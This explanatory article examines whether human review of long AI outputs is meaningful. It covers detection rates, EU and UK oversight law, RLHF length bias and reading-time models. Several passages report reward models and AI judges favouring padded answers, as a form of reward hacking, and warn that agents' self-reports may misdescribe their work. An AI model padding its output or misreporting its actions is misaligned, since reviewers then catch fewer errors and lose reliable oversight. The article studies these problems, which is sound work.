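# Long AI outputs and the quality of human review

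## What makes a human review meaningful rather than a rubber stamp?

In human review of AI output, a person approves, corrects or rejects what an AI system has produced before it takes effect. Employers use it for hiring recommendations, software companies for code, and banks for credit decisions. It is also used to check the work of agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. AI systems write much faster than people read, so reviewers may get more text than they have time to read.

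Suppose a manager has ten minutes, or fifteen seconds a page, to approve an AI agent's forty-page plan for moving a company's customer records to a new supplier. On page 31, the plan calls for deleting the old database two days before anyone tests the backup. The manager reads the opening summary, skims the headings, checks that the budget matches last month's figure, and clicks "approve". The company's record of this approval will look the same as if the manager had spent the whole afternoon on the plan.

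A *reviewer* is the person who must approve, correct or reject an AI output before it takes effect. A review is *meaningful* when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. A *rubber stamp* is an approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the output was sound.

A review fails if even one requirement is missing. The manager with the forty-page plan lacks only time. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), gives an example where the manager lacks authority. A monitoring algorithm emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system.

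An approval is a rubber stamp if the reviewer would also have approved a flawed output, which is hard to judge from a single approval. Even the approval of a good plan can be a rubber stamp. A review can also be meaningful for one kind of error but not another. For example, a manager who checks only a plan's budget would probably stop a plan with the wrong total, but would not catch a problem with the backup.

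Reviewers face three separate burdens that people often confuse: length, verbosity and the number of requests. *Length* is how much there is to read, and some of it may be necessary. A plan for a sixty-step migration has to list all sixty steps, and a shorter version might omit the line that reveals an error. *Verbosity* is the use of words the reviewer doesn't need for the decision, and even a two-page memo can be full of them. The *number of requests* can be a burden even when each request is short and concise. If an agent asks for permission forty times, in one short line each, the reviewer may have stopped checking by the thirtieth request. This decline in attention is called *approval fatigue*. An organisation can cut verbosity without weakening the review, but cutting length or the number of requests may remove something the reviewer needed.

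The quality of a review of an agent's work also depends on whether the reviewer reads the *action log* or the *self-report*. The action log is an automatic, step-by-step record of what the agent did, and the self-report is the agent's own written account. The log is usually longer, but a reviewer who reads only the self-report relies on the agent to have described its work accurately.

### Detection and false rejection

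Two rates measure how well a reviewer separates good outputs from bad ones. The *detection rate* is the share of outputs with a material error that the reviewer correctly stops or corrects. An error is material if it ought to change the decision. The *false rejection rate* is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly stops. As an example, suppose four reviewers each check the same 100 outputs, 10 of which are faulty.

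| Reviewer | Faulty outputs stopped (of 10) | Sound outputs stopped (of 90) | Approval rate | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops ten at random (average result) | 1 | 9 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Reads with care | 8 | 2 | 90% | 80% | 2% |
| Distrusts everything | 10 | 30 | 60% | 100% | 33% |

The random reviewer and the careful one both approve 90 outputs, but the careful reviewer approves 2 faulty ones and the random reviewer approves 9. That is one in ten of the random reviewer's approvals, the same proportion the company would have had with no review. Whenever the detection rate equals the false rejection rate, the reviewer's verdict carries no information about the output.

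A line of algebra gives the general case. If *p* is the share of outputs that are faulty, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then

approval rate = 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

An organisation can't tell from its approval rate alone how well its reviewers catch errors, because that rate depends on three unknowns: the share of outputs that are faulty, the share of faulty outputs that reviewers stop (*d*), and the share of sound outputs that they stop (*f*). Even if the organisation knew that 10% of outputs were faulty, a 90% approval rate would fit both a reviewer who makes no mistakes and one who misses every error and stops 11% of the sound outputs.

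A high approval rate may just mean that the AI system is good. If only 1 output in 100 is faulty, a flawless reviewer approves 99 and a reviewer who approves everything approves 100, a difference too small to detect in a month of ordinary records. This problem gets worse as the system improves. Measuring the detection rate, the share of faulty outputs a reviewer catches, requires knowing which outputs were faulty, for instance by planting known errors (*seeded errors*) among them.

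Review quality depends on both the detection rate and the false rejection rate. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but is useless. The number of false rejections worth tolerating to catch one more error depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which will differ between a marketing plan and a drug dose.

### Automation bias and overreliance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system, both when it makes a suggestion and when it doesn't, instead of checking independently. If a fraud detector flags 50 claims out of 1,000 and an inspector opens only those 50, the inspector is trusting the detector about the other 950. One remedy the AP proposes is to mix randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select into the assessor's pile. The same text also gives an example of the more familiar form of the bias, trusting a system's suggestions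 too much, in which London police officers overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition.

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI output that is wrong. It is an event, whereas automation bias is a tendency, and a reviewer without that bias can still over-rely. The manager with the forty-page plan may think poorly of AI agents and still approve the plan because a meeting starts in ten minutes. Training that manager to be more sceptical would probably not help much. The rate of overreliance is 100% minus the detection rate, so a reviewer who detects 80% of faulty outputs over-relies on the other 20%.

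People can also make the opposite mistake and underrate a system even when it is known to be more accurate. The AP calls this algorithmic aversion, and it would show up as false rejections.

### What the law requires

Several legal systems rely on human review to make automated decisions acceptable, though critics argue that compulsory review can do harm by lending legitimacy to systems nobody really checks. Most of the rules cover only certain decisions about people or certain classes of AI system. None would normally apply to a plan for moving a database.

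Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The leasing federation Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

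Once it applies, the article will put its main demands on the people who build and deploy the system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must design and supply it so that the human overseers can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
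- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric match, such as a face picked out of a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article's requirements concern what overseers are able to do, and it sets no required detection rate or test of whether they catch errors.

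Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that appears in the AI Act. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences and argue that the causes of this bias do not match how the Act divides responsibility between providers, who make a system, and deployers, who use it. With long outputs, for example, the provider largely determines how much the system writes, while the deployer decides how much time the reviewer gets.

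Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can try to avoid the restriction by putting a human at the end of the process. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, addressed this in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

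In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau may already be making an automated decision when it calculates a score, provided that the lender or landlord who receives the score "draws strongly" on it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Involving a person at the bank therefore does not necessarily stop the score from counting as an automated decision. In October 2026, the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a fine for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, which Uber has appealed. The Dutch authority found those decisions fully automated, so the case does not show how much a human reviewer must read.

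Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define that phrase, but anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers may specify by regulation which cases do or do not qualify. Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. The organisation may usually still make the decision, but it must inform the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

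In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, expects the reviewer to assess the decision while the outcome can still change, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Consultation on the draft closed in May 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

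Most of the employers the ICO engaged with in its work on recruitment believed that their scoring tools merely supported human decisions, but the evidence it saw suggested otherwise. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them, without weighing the tool's score. The ICO classes those rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated, even though a human clicked the button each time. Some greens in the same batch may still have had a proper review.

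The US privacy group EPIC objected that the draft guidance's narrow scope could leave a loophole for systems that make all the meaningful decisions while a human presses a button. The ICO's reading of the recruitment case closes that loophole on paper, but employers are the first to judge whether their human involvement is meaningful, and the ICO's findings suggest that they often get this wrong.

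### Length and readability in the legal texts

Article 14, the Working Party's section on human involvement and the UK Act contain no rule on how long or how readable the reviewer's material may be. The closest requirements in Article 14 are for suitable "human-machine interface tools" and for overseers who can interpret the output correctly. A lawyer could argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system whose output nobody has time to read. That argument seems reasonable, but no court can have tested it because Article 14 does not yet apply. If anything, the Working Party's insistence on all the relevant data favours giving the reviewer more to read.

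The Article 29 Working Party notes that EU law requires organisations to give people "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" information about the use of their personal data. An employee who must review a decision about those people has no matching right.

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has come closest to addressing the problem. Its consultation text warns that too much data can overwhelm an assessor, asks organisations to consider carefully which data to show, and treats daily quotas as a threat to the quality of review. The AP argues that the less time an assessor has, the less meaningful the intervention is, but it sets no minimum because the right amount of time depends on the context. It published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.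 The consultation version is a set of questions for organisations to ask themselves, mainly about the data behind an algorithm's score. An organisation could work through every question in good faith and still give a manager only ten minutes to review forty pages.

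## Why do AI systems write at such length?

Much of the length comes from how developers train AI systems. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it on examples of good answers. Many then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer. This last stage can unintentionally reward length.

### How preference training rewards length

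RLHF has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Some developers use another AI model as the judge because it is cheaper. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, put the cost at about $0.05 per comparison, against $0.75 for a person.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to give any answer a score, so that the preferred answer in a pair tends to score higher.
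3. The developers train the AI system to write answers that score well. A penalty keeps its writing from drifting too far from where it started.

In the third step, the reward model replaces the people from the first step, so any mistake in its scores affects what the AI system writes.

The scores translate into probabilities. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

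1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Suppose annotators mostly judge answers by quality but slightly prefer longer ones, and the reward model learns both preferences. Its score is then quality plus, say, 0.004 points per word.

| Answer | Quality | Words | Length term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.0 | 100 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Padded | 1.6 | 300 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

On quality alone, the short answer would win about 60% of comparisons. With the length term, the padded answer wins about 60%.

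The third step magnifies this seemingly mild bias, because training pushes the AI system towards whichever answer scores higher. In *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the AI system maximises its score minus 0.04 times a measure of drift. If it was equally likely to write either answer at the start, the mathematical optimum would favour the padded one by *e*^(0.4/0.04), or about 22,000 to 1. Real training moves towards that optimum but doesn't reach it.

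### Evidence that longer answers win

Singhal and colleagues studied three collections of compared answers: one labelled by people, one based on upvotes for technical answers, and one generated by AI. The longer answer was preferred 56%, 60% and 63% of the time, respectively. Reward models trained on these comparisons amplified this preference. On the human-labelled collection, the correlation between score and length was 0.72. Training then increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and only 2% of the improvement in score came from anything other than length. For technical answers, 53% of the improvement came from other factors.

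The same researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On questions from the human-labelled collection, the system trained this way beat the starting model 56% of the time, almost as often as the system trained with a real reward model (58%). AI judges made these comparisons and may themselves have favoured longer answers. But the system trained on length alone gave answers averaging only 118 tokens, so their length can't fully explain its wins.

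AI judges can favor longer text more strongly than people do. Saito and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of conversations that people had already compared. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation and often disagreed with those who had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of this bias is zero when a judge agrees equally often in both cases. GPT-4 scored 0.33 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.43.

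These 2023 results don't show whether the longer answers were simply better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of the same answer that differ mainly in one feature. The researchers had a language model pad answers to 100 questions without adding substance, and reward models and AI judges preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time. They also tested list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across all five features, the average correlation between a feature and a reward model's choices was +0.36, but the correlation with people's choices was −0.12. The human data were limited to 100 pairs per feature, with three votes on each pair. Still, they suggest that people may choose longer answers in ordinary data partly because those answers contain more substance, and that models then reward the length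 itself.

In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five AI judges favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every model tested tended to favour the longer of two spoken responses that had received equal ratings.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers to school maths problems, one wrong and one correct. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but picked it much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was padded, and sometimes scored a concise wrong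 answer above it.

### What the corrections achieve and cost

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every word or character. In the example above, a penalty of 0.004 points per word would work perfectly. But reward models use different scales, so a penalty that is right for one can be far too strong or too weak for another. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried a single penalty on 33 reward models, and the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21.

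Their own method compares each answer with others of similar length. If a typical 100-word answer scores 1.9 and a typical 300-word answer scores 2.7, the short answer in the example is 0.5 above average and the padded one only 0.1 above, so the short answer again ranks higher. The method reduced the correlation to 0.02 without any retraining. However, it assumes that longer answers are no better on average, so it scores them too low when they are better.

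In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a small model to predict the reward model's score for an answer from its length alone. They then retrain the reward model so that its scores stop following that prediction but still match people's choices. In their data, the score rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened out, so a fixed penalty per word would have been wrong for most long answers.

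Counterfactual pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the losing answer was padded. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, used some rewrites that changed the length but kept the content, and others that did the reverse. They first tested nearly 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, and found that changing the length alone usually reversed a reward model's choice in 47% of them.

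Fein and colleagues find the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates padded from concise answers, and remove it before the model computes a score.

Several of these studies measure success by the *length-controlled win rate*, an estimate of how often one system's answers would beat another's if length had no influence on the judge. It is harder to manipulate than an ordinary win rate. Huang and colleagues report that when the same AI system is told to be brief or wordy, its ordinary win rate varies by 28% and its length-controlled rate by 11%. The length-controlled ranking of AI systems also matched a ranking based on people's votes more closely, with a correlation of 0.975, compared with 0.927 for the ordinary ranking.

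| Correction | What it achieved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with answers of similar length (Huang and colleagues) | In one test, answers shrank from 2,404 to 1,867 characters and the length-controlled win rate rose from 42% to 51% | A few of the 33 reward models became less accurate, by about one point at worst |
| Fitted curve (Zhao and colleagues) | In one test, answers shrank from 254 to 174 tokens and the length-controlled win rate rose from 59% to 62% | Where people preferred the longer answer, accuracy fell from 81% to 74% |
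| Rewrites of length and content (Kim and colleagues) | Answers became 45% shorter and the length-controlled win rate rose from 19% to 37% | The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 72% to 49% |
| Padded losing answers (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Disagreement with people over padded answers fell by 3.4 points | Disagreement rose by 4.7 points for list formatting and 3.8 for flattery |
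| Removal of an internal direction (Fein and colleagues) | Among answers to the same open-ended question, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 | Average accuracy on a general test slipped from 70.1% to 69.3% |

Some of these drawbacks are less serious than they look. Zhao and colleagues point out that a reward model could get every pair right just by counting words when people preferred the longer answer, so lower accuracy on those pairs may only mean that the model relies less on length. The model's accuracy rose from 57% to 66% on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer.

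The result from Kim and colleagues is harder to interpret. Their corrected reward model had stopped relying on length, but it scored between 49% and 53% in all four categories of their chat test, where guessing gets 50%, so it wasn't much good at recognising quality. The uncorrected model averaged 49%, so the correction did not ruin a good reward model, and the AI system trained with the corrected one did improve.

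*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time redirects training pressure towards others. The increased disagreement over formatting and flattery shown in the table could be an example, although Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute it to overcorrection.

All five studies measured success by scores, benchmarks or win rates, and none tested whether a reviewer finds more errors in the shorter answers.

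### Causes outside preference training

Training can lengthen answers even without human preferences. For maths problems, developers can reward a model for reaching the right result. Some methods spread the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so a longer wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens under one such method, while correct answers stayed at 212. The effect is small and comes from only 100 problems, but padding is worst for reviewers when the answer is wrong.

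Uncertainty may also make models write more. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models used more words when they were less certain, and the wordier answers were often less accurate.

The low cost of generating text also encourages length. A person who writes a forty-page plan spends days on it, which discourages unnecessary pages. Suppose an AI system's output costs $10 per million tokens. A 20,000-word plan, or about 27,000 tokens, then costs 27 cents to generate. A manager who reads 240 words a minute and costs the company $60 an hour needs 83 minutes to read it, or $83 of working time. Nearly all the cost of extra length now comes from reading it, and a manager who has only ten minutes can't finish the plan.

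Agents add text because they work in steps. Many write a sentence or two before each action, for example to say which file they are about to open and why. At 40 words a step, a 200-step task produces 8,000 words of narration before the agent writes its final report. Some of this narration helps the agent, since a language model keeps track of earlier steps through the text in its context, but a reviewer may need much less of it.

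Users also ask for length. Someone who requests a "comprehensive" plan will probably get a long one, and may not be the person who has to review it.

### Are answers getting longer?

The evidence for a trend over time is weak. Borisov and colleagues gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as a question about the largest planet in the solar system. They counted the characters each model wrote beyond the shortest sufficient answer, took the median for each of three kinds of prompt, and averaged the three medians. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the most concise, with 23 extra characters. The much newer GPT-5.2 wrote 87.

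Newer models were slightly wordier overall. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and extra length was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. A correlation that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. There were also clear exceptions, such as GPT-5, which was the most concise model on factual questions, with a median of 8.5 extra characters. Wordiness therefore seems to depend more on developers' choices than on a model's age or ability, and some developers offer a setting to control it. The ranking dates from January 2026, before today's leading models, and covers only short replies. The trend may differ for plans, code and reports.

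### When the length is needed

Judges sometimes prefer longer answers because those answers are better. When *Judging the Judges* compared complete answers with truncated versions, all five AI judges preferred the complete ones, with accuracies between 88% and 100%, including the judge that otherwise liked concise answers. Zhao and colleagues accept that people often want explanations with supporting evidence, and doubt that human preferences are entirely independent of length.

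A reward model that penalizes long answers may therefore teach an AI system to leave out the working that would let a reviewer spot a mistake. A shorter migration plan would help the manager only if it kept the line about deleting the old database.

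## How could length lower the number of errors a reviewer catches?

Length could lower the detection rate in at least four ways. A reviewer may run out of time, decide checking isn't worth the effort, take fluent detail as a sign of competent work, or stop expecting errors because they are rare. All four could affect the same reviewer in one session, but they lead to different predictions.

| Mechanism | How the error gets through | Prediction |
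|---|---|---|
| Limited reading time | The reviewer never reaches the faulty passage | More time raises the detection rate, and more text lowers it even for a reviewer who tries hard |
| Private cost of checking | The reviewer chooses not to read | More time changes little unless the reviewer also has more to lose from a missed error |
| Fluent detail | The reviewer trusts the text and checks less | People miss the same error more often in polished, detailed text than in rough text, even with ample time |
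| Rarity of errors | The reviewer looks at the error but doesn't expect one | The detection rate falls as the AI system improves, even if every output is short |

### Running out of time

Suppose an 8,000-word plan contains one error, and a reviewer has ten minutes to read ten one-minute passages, each chosen at random. Reading carefully at 200 words a minute, the reviewer covers one-fortieth of the plan in each passage. The chance that none of the ten passages contains the error is (39/40)¹⁰, or about 78%, so the reviewer has about a 22% chance of reading it.

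Search theory, which the mathematician B. O. Koopman developed for finding ships and submarines, has a general formula for this. Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, a supplement to Koopman's work, derives it by adding up the chance of detection over many short looks. For a reviewer who reads *v* words a minute for *T* minutes in a text of *L* words, the chance of reading the error is 1 − exp(−*vT*/*L*). Reading an error doesn't guarantee recognising it, so the result must be multiplied by *p*, the chance that the reviewer recognises the error after reading it:

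detection rate = *p*(1 − exp(−*vT*/*L*)).

The table applies this to a ten-minute review with *v* = 200 and *p* = 0.8. These figures are illustrations, not measurements.

| Length in words | Random scan | Reading from the start | Random scan, error spread over two passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69% | 80% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 51% | 80% | 32% |
| 8,000 | 18% | 20% | 4% |
| 20,000 | 8% | 8% | under 1% |

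Reading from the start works better than scanning at random for short texts, because a random scan wastes time on passages the reviewer has already seen. For long texts, the two methods catch about the same share of errors, but a reviewer who reads from the start misses every error past the point where time runs out. For example, a manager with ten minutes to read a forty-page, 20,000-word plan from the start gets through four pages and cannot catch a mistake on page 31.

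Some errors are visible only to a reviewer who has read two separate passages. For example, the date on page 31 for deleting the old database may fall before the date on page 12 for testing the backup, but neither page looks wrong alone. The chance of reading both passages is roughly the square of the chance of reading one, so these errors become much harder to catch as the text grows and the reviewer reads a smaller share of it.

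The formula makes two important assumptions. One is that a reviewer who reads an error without recognising it won't recognise it on rereading. If each reading gave a new chance of recognising the error, the random scan would catch 80% of errors in 1,000 words instead of 69%, but still only 18% in 8,000 words, because the reviewer would rarely read anything twice.

The other assumption is that the text contains exactly one error, however long it is. If an 8,000-word plan had four errors and a 2,000-word plan had one, a random scan would find at least one error in 54% of the long plans and 51% of the short ones. Length would do little harm if the reviewer rejected a plan after finding one error. It would do much more harm if the reviewer fixed that error and approved the rest, because on average more than three of the long plan's four errors would remain.

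### How fast people read and what they notice

A careful reading speed of 200 words a minute is plausible. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300.

Checking is probably slower than ordinary reading. Brysbaert describes old tests in which students had to mark a word that spoiled the sense of a short paragraph. They read about 309 words a minute on easy texts, 212 on a harder test, and 130 to 154 on another. A reviewer using the random scan on an 8,000-word plan would catch 12% of errors at 130 words a minute and 25% at 300.

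Skimming the 8,000-word plan at 450 words a minute would catch more errors than careful reading if the reviewer still recognised at least 41% of the errors in the text they skimmed. That speed is the reading researcher Carver's figure for skimming, although Brysbaert found no evidence for distinct reading speeds beyond the difference between reading and scanning. Recognising 41% may be realistic for errors like a missing heading, but probably not for errors like two conflicting dates.

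According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people find spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning, which require them to combine information from several words or sentences. Noise makes errors of meaning harder to find but doesn't affect the detection of spelling mistakes. A reviewer who corrects three typos in an AI-written plan may therefore feel thorough but miss a more important error of meaning.

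In *What impacts success in proofreading?*, Mouthaan and Vitello (2022) tentatively suggest giving proofreaders shorter sections and more time when a text is hard to check. That fits the time model, but they found very little research on proofreading and say their suggestions still need testing.

### When checking doesn't pay for the reviewer

More time helps only if the reviewer uses it. Reading 8,000 words at 200 words a minute takes 40 minutes, which costs $40 at $60 an hour. Suppose 1% of plans contain a material error and the reviewer recognises 80% of errors after reading the whole plan. Reading then prevents a mistake in 0.8% of cases. If a missed error would cost the reviewer *D* dollars, reading pays for the reviewer only when

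0.008 × *D* > $40, or *D* > $5,000.

Here *D* is whatever the reviewer personally stands to lose, such as a bonus, reputation or sleep. The $40 is also a personal loss, because even if the company pays for the time, the reviewer gives up 40 minutes of other work, which a boss may notice more than a careful review.

Now suppose the error would cost the company $200,000, while the manager would get a reprimand they would pay $500 to avoid. Reading the plan costs $40. It is worth 0.008 × $500 = $4 to the manager and 0.008 × $200,000 = $1,600 to the company. The manager can therefore benefit from skipping a review that is worth forty times its cost to the company. Customers whose records disappear may lose even more.

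This wouldn't give the manager a reason to read only part of the plan. One minute of reading costs $1 and covers one-fortieth of the text, so if the error is equally likely to be anywhere, the threshold is still $5,000. Real plans usually have a few passages that are more likely to contain serious errors, so a reviewer has some reason to read those first.

The threshold grows with length, from $625 for 1,000 words to $12,500 for 20,000. It also grows as the AI system gets better. If 1 plan in 1,000 has an error, reading 8,000 words is worthwhile only if more than $50,000 is at stake. Adding a second reviewer can also weaken the incentive to read. Someone who believes that a colleague has already caught 80% of the errors needs $25,000 at stake to justify reading, because only 0.2% of plans would still be faulty.

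These figures come from simple assumptions, and many people check work out of duty even when the effort outweighs the benefit to them. Still, the model shows that reviewers may approve work without properly checking it for reasons other than laziness or ignorance. It also suggests that an organisation could give reviewers four times as long and see little improvement if they face no consequences for missing an error.

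### Fluent detail as a sign of competence

A reviewer who can't check everything has to decide how much to trust the text, and fluent detail may influence that decision. When people wrote all plans, a detailed plan was some evidence of care because the author had to learn the details before writing them down.

Suppose that half of human authors are careful, and that 80% of careful authors but only 20% of careless ones write detailed plans. A reviewer who sees a detailed plan can then be 80% confident that its author was careful. But if an AI system writes in detail whether or not it has the facts right, detail is not evidence of quality, and the reviewer's confidence should stay at 50%. A reviewer who still treats detail as a sign of care will check the AI's plan too little.

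The idea that long, polished answers lead reviewers to miss more errors is a hypothesis. Mouthaan and Vitello report that people read predictable words faster and often skim common ones, which may make errors harder to detect. But this evidence about single words is far from showing that a manager would trust a migration plan because it reads well. Reviewers could also learn to distrust polished AI text, or find a very long answer suspicious. Experiments that vary the length of AI explanations test part of this hypothesis.

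### When errors are rare

People often miss things they rarely encounter, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as hard to reduce.

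Length could have a similar effect within a single document. If an AI system pads a two-page plan containing one error to forty pages, the share of pages with an error falls from one in two to one in forty. A reviewer who reads every page may stop expecting a problem long before reaching the error. It is unknown whether readers treat pages the way these participants treated images.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were about as good at telling them from other items, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. A reviewer who did the same would catch fewer faulty outputs and wrongly reject fewer sound ones. As an illustration, a reviewer who normally catches 84% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 16% of sound ones could, with the same ability but demanding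 more evidence, catch only 50% and wrongly reject 2%.

The shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but the true effect may be smaller. Shifts tended to be larger in small studies, which may mean that journals were more likely to publish striking results. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when participants learned after every decision whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. People who approve AI plans seldom find out immediately whether they were right, so these experiments may exaggerate the problem for them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) describe a field experiment in which people looked for blast cells, a possible sign of leukaemia, in medical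 images. The cells appeared in 20% of the images throughout, but participants missed fewer of them when the images used for feedback were a balanced mix of those with and without blast cells. How often people expect to find a target therefore seems to affect how many they miss, as does the actual number of targets.

Boredom may be another cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among L shapes 1,420 times, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After one in four searches, they asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained most of the low-prevalence effect, although they believe that rarity also has some direct influence. People whose minds wandered missed more targets and also reported more that weren't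 there. That looks more like reduced ability than a demand for stronger evidence before reporting a target, so it doesn't fully agree with the combined results from earlier experiments. If mind wandering is the main cause, a long and repetitive action log could lead even a reviewer who expects errors to miss them.

The evidence from reading tasks is mixed. When people handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, cyberattacks were more likely to succeed if they made up 1% of the messages than if they were more common, which resembles the results with images. But Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found a shift in the opposite direction in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. Participants approved or rejected 240 proposals for scientific studies, and after the first 96, the researchers made unethical proposals rarer for some of them. Those participants began to reject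 more of the ethically ambiguous proposals.

The difference may depend on what the reviewer is judging. Whether a study is ethical is partly a matter of degree, so people can widen their idea of what counts as unethical when clear cases disappear. That is harder to do with a factual question, such as whether a plan deletes a database before the backup test. When errors are rare, reviewers might therefore become fussier about tone or risk but still miss conflicting dates. Caruso and colleagues also point to feedback as an explanation, because people tend to widen a category when nobody tells them whether they are right. Neither reading task varied the length of the text.

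### When a longer text helps

Extra words often make an error easier to recognise, an effect the time model above leaves out. If a plan lists only "delete old database, 3 May", a reviewer has little reason to object. If it also lists the backup test on 5 May, the reviewer can easily see that the database will be deleted before the backup is tested.

To allow for this, let the chance of recognition rise with length, quickly at first and then more slowly towards 80%. One simple formula is *p* = 0.8*L*/(*L* + 500), chosen purely for illustration. With ten minutes and a random scan at 200 words a minute, it gives:

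| Length in words | Chance of reading the error | Chance of recognising it once read | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | almost 100% | 27% | 27% |
| 500 | 98% | 40% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 53% | 46% |
| 2,000 | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 22% | 75% | 17% |

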